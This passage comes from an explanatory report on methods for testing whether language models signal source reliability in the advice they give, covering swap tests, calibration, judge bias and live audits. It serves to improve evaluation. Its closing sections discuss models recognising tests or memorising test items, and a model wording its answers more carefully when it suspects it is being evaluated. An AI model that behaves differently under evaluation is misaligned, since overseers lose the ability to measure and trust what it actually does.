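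Schuster and colleagues define source preference by a similar subtraction, but it measures which value a model picks, not how firmly the model words it. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (Ravikiran and Vohra, 2026) reports a large test that also measures choices rather than wording. Four models answered multiple-choice questions, then saw each question again with a sentence saying that somebody had chosen a particular wrong option. Among questions the models had first answered correctly, they switched to the wrong option 41.1% of the time when "a subject expert" had chosen it and 12.5% when "most people" had. GPT-5.4 followed the expert in 17.0% of cases and Gemma-4-31B in 66.0%.

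Ravikiran and Vohra also described the source as correct 20%, 50% or 90% of the time. Gemma switched in 1.3%, 8.8% and 58.6% of cases, respectively. Qwen3-32B switched in 26–28% of cases at all three levels, and GPT-5.4 in 7–10%. Two models can therefore follow a source about equally often on average while only one adjusts to its stated accuracy. The figures don't show which model behaved best, because following a source that is right 90% of the time can be sensible.

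In this design, the expert "chose" an option but the student "guessed" it, so the difference in results may come from the verb. In a swap test, the two prompts should be identical except for the source.

The test also needs to allow for answers that change even when the prompt doesn't. Satla and Nagaraj asked GPT-4o 50 reasoning questions, then asked them again with the options relabelled. It got 39 right both times, although 11 answers changed. Five went from right to wrong, five from wrong to right, and one from one wrong answer to another. Repeating the original prompt changed four answers. For the waterfall, developers should run each prompt many times. If endorsement varies by 0.05 between identical prompts, a shift of 0.05 is not evidence of an effect.

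### Where soundness figures could come from

The figures of 0.90 and 0.50 are the hardest part of the test to get. The most direct way is to have experts check a random sample of claims from each kind of source. With 100 claims from each, the margins of error would be about 6 percentage points for the guides and 10 for the forum, so the ideal shift would lie between roughly 0.29 and 0.51. That range is narrow enough to show that a shift of 0.05 is too small, but not to rank two models with shifts of 0.35 and 0.45.

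The experts must also judge each claim for a particular kind of reader. "The path is fine in ordinary shoes" might be sound for nearly all hill runners but for only half of ordinary visitors. A single figure for the whole forum would hide this difference.

Published ratings of websites are easier to get, but a rating of 0.7 doesn't mean that 70% of a site's claims are sound. A site's rating is also the same for every subject. Ashkinaze and colleagues say that nobody has large-scale reliability data for combinations of source and claim, which is partly why they used only news sites.

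Developers can avoid the problem by inventing a source and giving the model its record, for example ten earlier tips from the forum, five of which proved wrong for visitors. They can then use the record to work out how much the model's wording should shift. However, this tests whether a model can use a record it is given, and real search results rarely include one.

### Calibration by wording level

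The swap test measures the difference between two answers, and both can still be wrong. A model that endorsed the guide's claim at 0.50 and the forum's at 0.10 would have a perfect shift of 0.40 and be far too doubtful about both. A calibration test catches this by sorting answers according to how firm they are and checking how often the advice at each level is sound:

error = Σ (answers at this level ÷ all answers) × |meant level − share that is sound|

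This is a version of expected calibration error, a standard measure that *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) applies to wording. The table calculates it for 200 imaginary answers.

| Wording | Answers | Meant as | Sound | Share sound | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat statement | 100 | 0.95 | 85 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| Cautious | 60 | 0.60 | 42 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
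| Flagged as a joke | 40 | 0.05 | 4 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

The error is (100 × 0.10 + 60 × 0.10 + 40 × 0.05) ÷ 200 = 18 ÷ 200 = 0.09. The four jokes with sound advice might be satirical stories that contain a true warning, like the one about bleach and vinegar. With only 40 answers in that row, the gap of 0.05 could easily be due to chance.

The two gaps of 0.10 have different consequences. The flat statements were too confident, so 15 readers in 100 got firm advice that was wrong for them, when the wording implied about five would. The cautious answers were not confident enough, so some readers may have ignored good advice. The formula penalizes both errors equally, and its score would be the same whether the 15 wrong answers were about footwear or medicines.

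A useless model can even get a perfect score. Of the 200 pieces of advice, 131 (65.5%) were sound. If a model put "this will probably work" in front of every piece, including the jokes, and the phrase stood for a probability of 0.655, its error would be zero, but readers would learn nothing about which advice to follow. The swap test would detect this problem because the model's shift would be zero for every pair.

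The values in the "meant as" column need evidence too. Eikema and colleagues took the values for their hedges from a 2022 meta-analysis by Vogel and colleagues, which averaged how people interpret 35 expressions from "impossible" to "definite". Because people interpret the same phrase differently, Yeh and colleagues represent each phrase as a spread of probabilities. Their measure penalises a wrong answer most when its wording is confident and readers agree on what it means. Their experiments used language models in place of human readers.

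Models also use the same phrase differently in different tasks. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, measured how consistent 13 models' answers were when the models used each hedge. The usual confidence level estimated for a hedge on one set of questions was off by 0.08–0.16 on similar questions and by 0.12–0.29 on a different task. Developers should therefore measure calibration separately for subjects such as cooking and medicine.

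Some of these differences may be deliberate. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues point out that a model may avoid extreme words about cancer or floods because caution is appropriate there, and that their score can't distinguish appropriate caution from poor calibration. A wording test has the same limitation, which is another reason to report serious subjects separately.

### Missed and needless signals

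An assistant can err by leaving out a setting the reader needed (a missed signal) or by mentioning one that makes no difference (a needless signal). Suppose 50 of 200 test questions call for a signal.

| | Missed signals | Needless signals | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20 of 50 (40%) | 3 of 150 (2%) | 23 |
| Model B | 2 of 50 (4%) | 21 of 150 (14%) | 23 |

Both models handle 88.5% of the questions correctly, so accuracy alone isn't enough to choose between them. Model B is clearly better for questions about medicines, where one missed signal can do more harm than many needless ones. Model A might be better for questions about coffee, because readers would see fewer pointless caveats.

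Testers have to decide in advance which questions call for a signal, based on the source, a description of the reader and the likely harm. They should count a signal only if it gives the reader the information they need. In the waterfall example, "according to an online forum" would not count, but "hill runners say ordinary shoes are fine" would, because it lets a visitor with weak ankles see that the advice may not suit them.

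The test also needs controls in which the usual ranking of sources is wrong. Suppose the park authority's page about Corrin Falls dates from 2019, and a hill runner posted on a forum last week that a landslip has covered the path, with a photograph of the closure notice. The assistant should believe the forum post. A model that learned only to trust official sites and doubt forums would do well on the ordinary swap pairs but fail here. A matched version of the prompt, in which the park page was updated this morning to say that the path has reopened, tests whether the model responds to the dates or has become easy to persuade.

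*Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a similar design, in which evaluators report both how often a model correctly switches to a different source and how often it switches wrongly on matched controls. It suggests pairing each question with a verified update, a plausible false update and insufficient evidence.

A model can also get the landslip question right for a bad reason, such as distrusting the park's page because it is short. In a test about out-of-date documents, *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) handles this problem by scoring the reason for each objection, since it is easy to get a flag for the wrong reason. In the waterfall test, an answer should get full credit only if it mentions the landslip or the age of the page.

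### Grading the answers

Raters who estimate endorsement, whether people or models, should see only the answer, because knowing the source could affect their estimate. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) had four models assess 4,800 statements. The models agreed closely when the author was hidden, but their agreement broke down when the prompt named an author, and all four gave lower scores to statements attributed to Chinese people. Different raters should decide whether a signal was missing, because that requires seeing the source.

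Human raters are slow and expensive, so most developers will want a model to do much of the grading. Giving the model a checklist helps. In *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition*, Sheth, Jonke and colleagues (2026) had a model write 30 questions for judging summaries and 30 for judging answers based on retrieved passages. Several closely fit this problem, such as whether a summary drops words like "may" or "suggests", turns a possibility into a fact, credits an opinion to the wrong person or leaves out "a critical qualifying condition".

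The judge scores each question from 1 to 10, and a small program trained on human labels turns the scores into a verdict. On answers based on retrieved passages in four languages, this reached an average balanced accuracy of 81.6%, compared with 76.7% for simply asking the model for a verdict. (Balanced accuracy gives equal weight to good and bad answers.)

None of the 60 questions asks whether the source was joking or was writing for a different kind of reader. An answer that faithfully repeated the hill runners' claim could therefore pass them all. A checklist for advice should add questions like these:

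- Did the writer of the source mean the advice seriously?
- Does the answer include every condition that this reader might not meet?
- Would someone who stopped after the first sentence act safely?

Yes-or-no questions seem to work well, since *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites evidence that such checklists make judges agree more.

Agreement doesn't prove that a judge detects changes that matter. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, compare a judge that never changes its verdict to a thermometer stuck at one reading. They made small edits to scientific claims and had people decide which edits made a claim go further beyond its evidence. Seven model judges kept the same verdict for 94.5% of harmless edits but changed it for only 31.9% of the edits that mattered.

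All seven judges were better at noticing when a claim covered more cases than at noticing when it sounded more certain. This is a problem for tests of wording, because the judges tended to miss edits that removed a hedge or a condition. They would be more likely to object to "The path is fine in any shoes" than to "The path is definitely fine in ordinary shoes." Before using a judge, developers should therefore give it pairs of answers that differ only in a hedge and see whether its scores change.

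Judges may also prefer confident answers. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?*, raised the concern that they penalise hedged ones. Datta and Baitalik (2026), in *Confidence as a Tie-Breaker*, found that this depends on whether the judge scores answers one at a time or compares them. In their pilot, GPT-4o-mini accepted 95% of correct confident answers and only 60% of correct hedged ones. Much of that difference came from awkward translations, and the gap vanished in a repaired test with 5,120 answers. But when the judge had to compare two correct answers, it chose the confident one in 1,276 of 1,280 cases and never the hedged one. The test covered only one small judge and short factual answers, but the result is still a good reason to have judges score answers one at a time.

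Developers should compare any judge's verdicts with labels from people who haven't seen those verdicts. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) set a minimum of 90% agreement in advance, and its judging system reached 96%. On a second sample with more fabricated citations, the system was only about 72% accurate. A judge that identifies satire could likewise do well on a sample with few jokes but become much less accurate when there are many.

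Raw agreement is also misleading when most answers are fine. Suppose a human and a judge each find a missed signal in 10% of answers. By chance, they would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of answers. If they agree on 91%, they are only halfway from chance to perfect agreement, since (0.91 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) examined 541,000 judgments from 21 judges and found that raw agreement was 33–41 points higher than agreement corrected for chance.

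Human raters disagree too. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), a judge's scores correlated at 0.58 with the average of three people's scores for image generation, but at only about 0.16 for inventing acronyms. Overall, the judge agreed with the people about as well as they agreed with one another. But if people can't agree on whether an answer needed a signal, a judge's agreement with them is little evidence that it is right. Developers should rewrite or drop questions that divide raters in this way.

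### What readers do next

An answer can satisfy every rater and still not change what readers do. A reader-outcome test checks for this by having people read an answer and then make a decision that has a known right choice. In the waterfall example, researchers could briefly describe a visitor to each participant and ask whether that visitor should set out in ordinary shoes. The advice would fit only half of the visitors described.

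Suppose the plain answer leads 90% of people with a suitable visitor to say yes, and 85% of those with an unsuitable one. When the answer adds that the advice comes from hill runners, these figures fall to 86% and 40%. The added phrase has prevented a bad decision for 45% of the unsuitable visitors and put off 4% of the suitable ones. These percentages are estimates of r and f, the two unknown numbers in the rule for when to mention a setting. Asking again a week later with new descriptions would show whether people remembered the tip but forgot that it came from hill runners.

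Some participants should get no advice, so that the test can show how much good advice helps and how much bad advice hurts. Satla and Nagaraj tested models, not people, on finding the best reward on a map. On two maps, the models succeeded 78.8% of the time with helpful directions and 3.8% with misleading ones. That comparison can't separate the two effects. On 96 further maps, they also ran the models without advice and found that misleading directions lowered success by 18.75 percentage points for one model and 13.54 for another, even when the models could see the whole map.

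Asking people whether they liked an answer is a poor substitute for checking its wording against the source. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* found that user ratings reflect expectations more than performance. A reader who is never told that the advice came from hill runners may give the answer five stars before trying it.

### Auditing live products

Laboratory tests leave out the search index, the text cleaning and the page layout, so auditors also need to test the products people use, as the EBU and BBC did for news. An audit of advice could use questions whose best-matching source is a satirical article, a scene from a novel, a forum thread or a professional manual, and report the results separately for each type of source.

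Live answers change from one run to the next. If a product presents a satirical tip as serious in one run out of ten, an auditor who asks once will probably miss the problem. Asking ten times gives the auditor a 65% chance of seeing it at least once, and reaching 95% takes 29 runs. Setting a model's temperature to zero doesn't solve this, because hosted models can still vary between calls, as Ravikiran and Vohra note.

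Auditors should report how often each error occurs and save the full answer, the date and a copy of every linked page. They should also keep some questions private and reword the others, because a fix may cover only the original question, as happened with the glue queries.

An outside auditor can't run a true source-swap test on a live product, because the company controls what the search returns. Test pages planted on the web would reach real users, as the bixonimania papers did. The company can swap the source inside its own system without showing anyone the result, so regulators or customers could ask it to publish how much the wording shifts.

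### Models that have seen the test or recognise it

A model may have read a test's questions during training. If it has seen the published *Phare* prompts, for example, it could reject those particular jokes without being any better at recognising satire. Ashkinaze and colleagues reduced this risk by generating new questions from public statistics, such as Angola's ratio of teachers to pupils in 1984. Those questions probably aren't in the training data, even if the statistics are. Test developers could similarly keep a template for swap pairs and fill in a new place, hazard and source each time.

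Invented places, which the SMeL Test also uses, have a different weakness. A model may notice that Corrin Falls doesn't exist and become cautious for that reason alone. Models can treat planted facts differently, as Qwen3-8B did before Sutradhar and Roger retrained it. To check for this, developers can ask the model in a separate conversation whether the place is real, and repeat the test with real but obscure places. If the shift is 0.40 for invented waterfalls and 0.05 for real ones, the result for the invented ones is misleading.

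A model might also word its advice more carefully when it suspects a test. Ravikiran and Vohra included the sentence "This question was selected from an evaluation set" in one control prompt, and accuracy was about 50% with or without it. But a multiple-choice question with a one-letter answer already looks like a test, and accuracy on such questions may be harder to change than the number of caveats in an answer. A better check would put the same swap pairs into two formats, a benchmark and imitations of ordinary chats that include typing errors, small talk and side questions. If the model signals the source much more often in the benchmark format, developers should rely on the figures from the chats.
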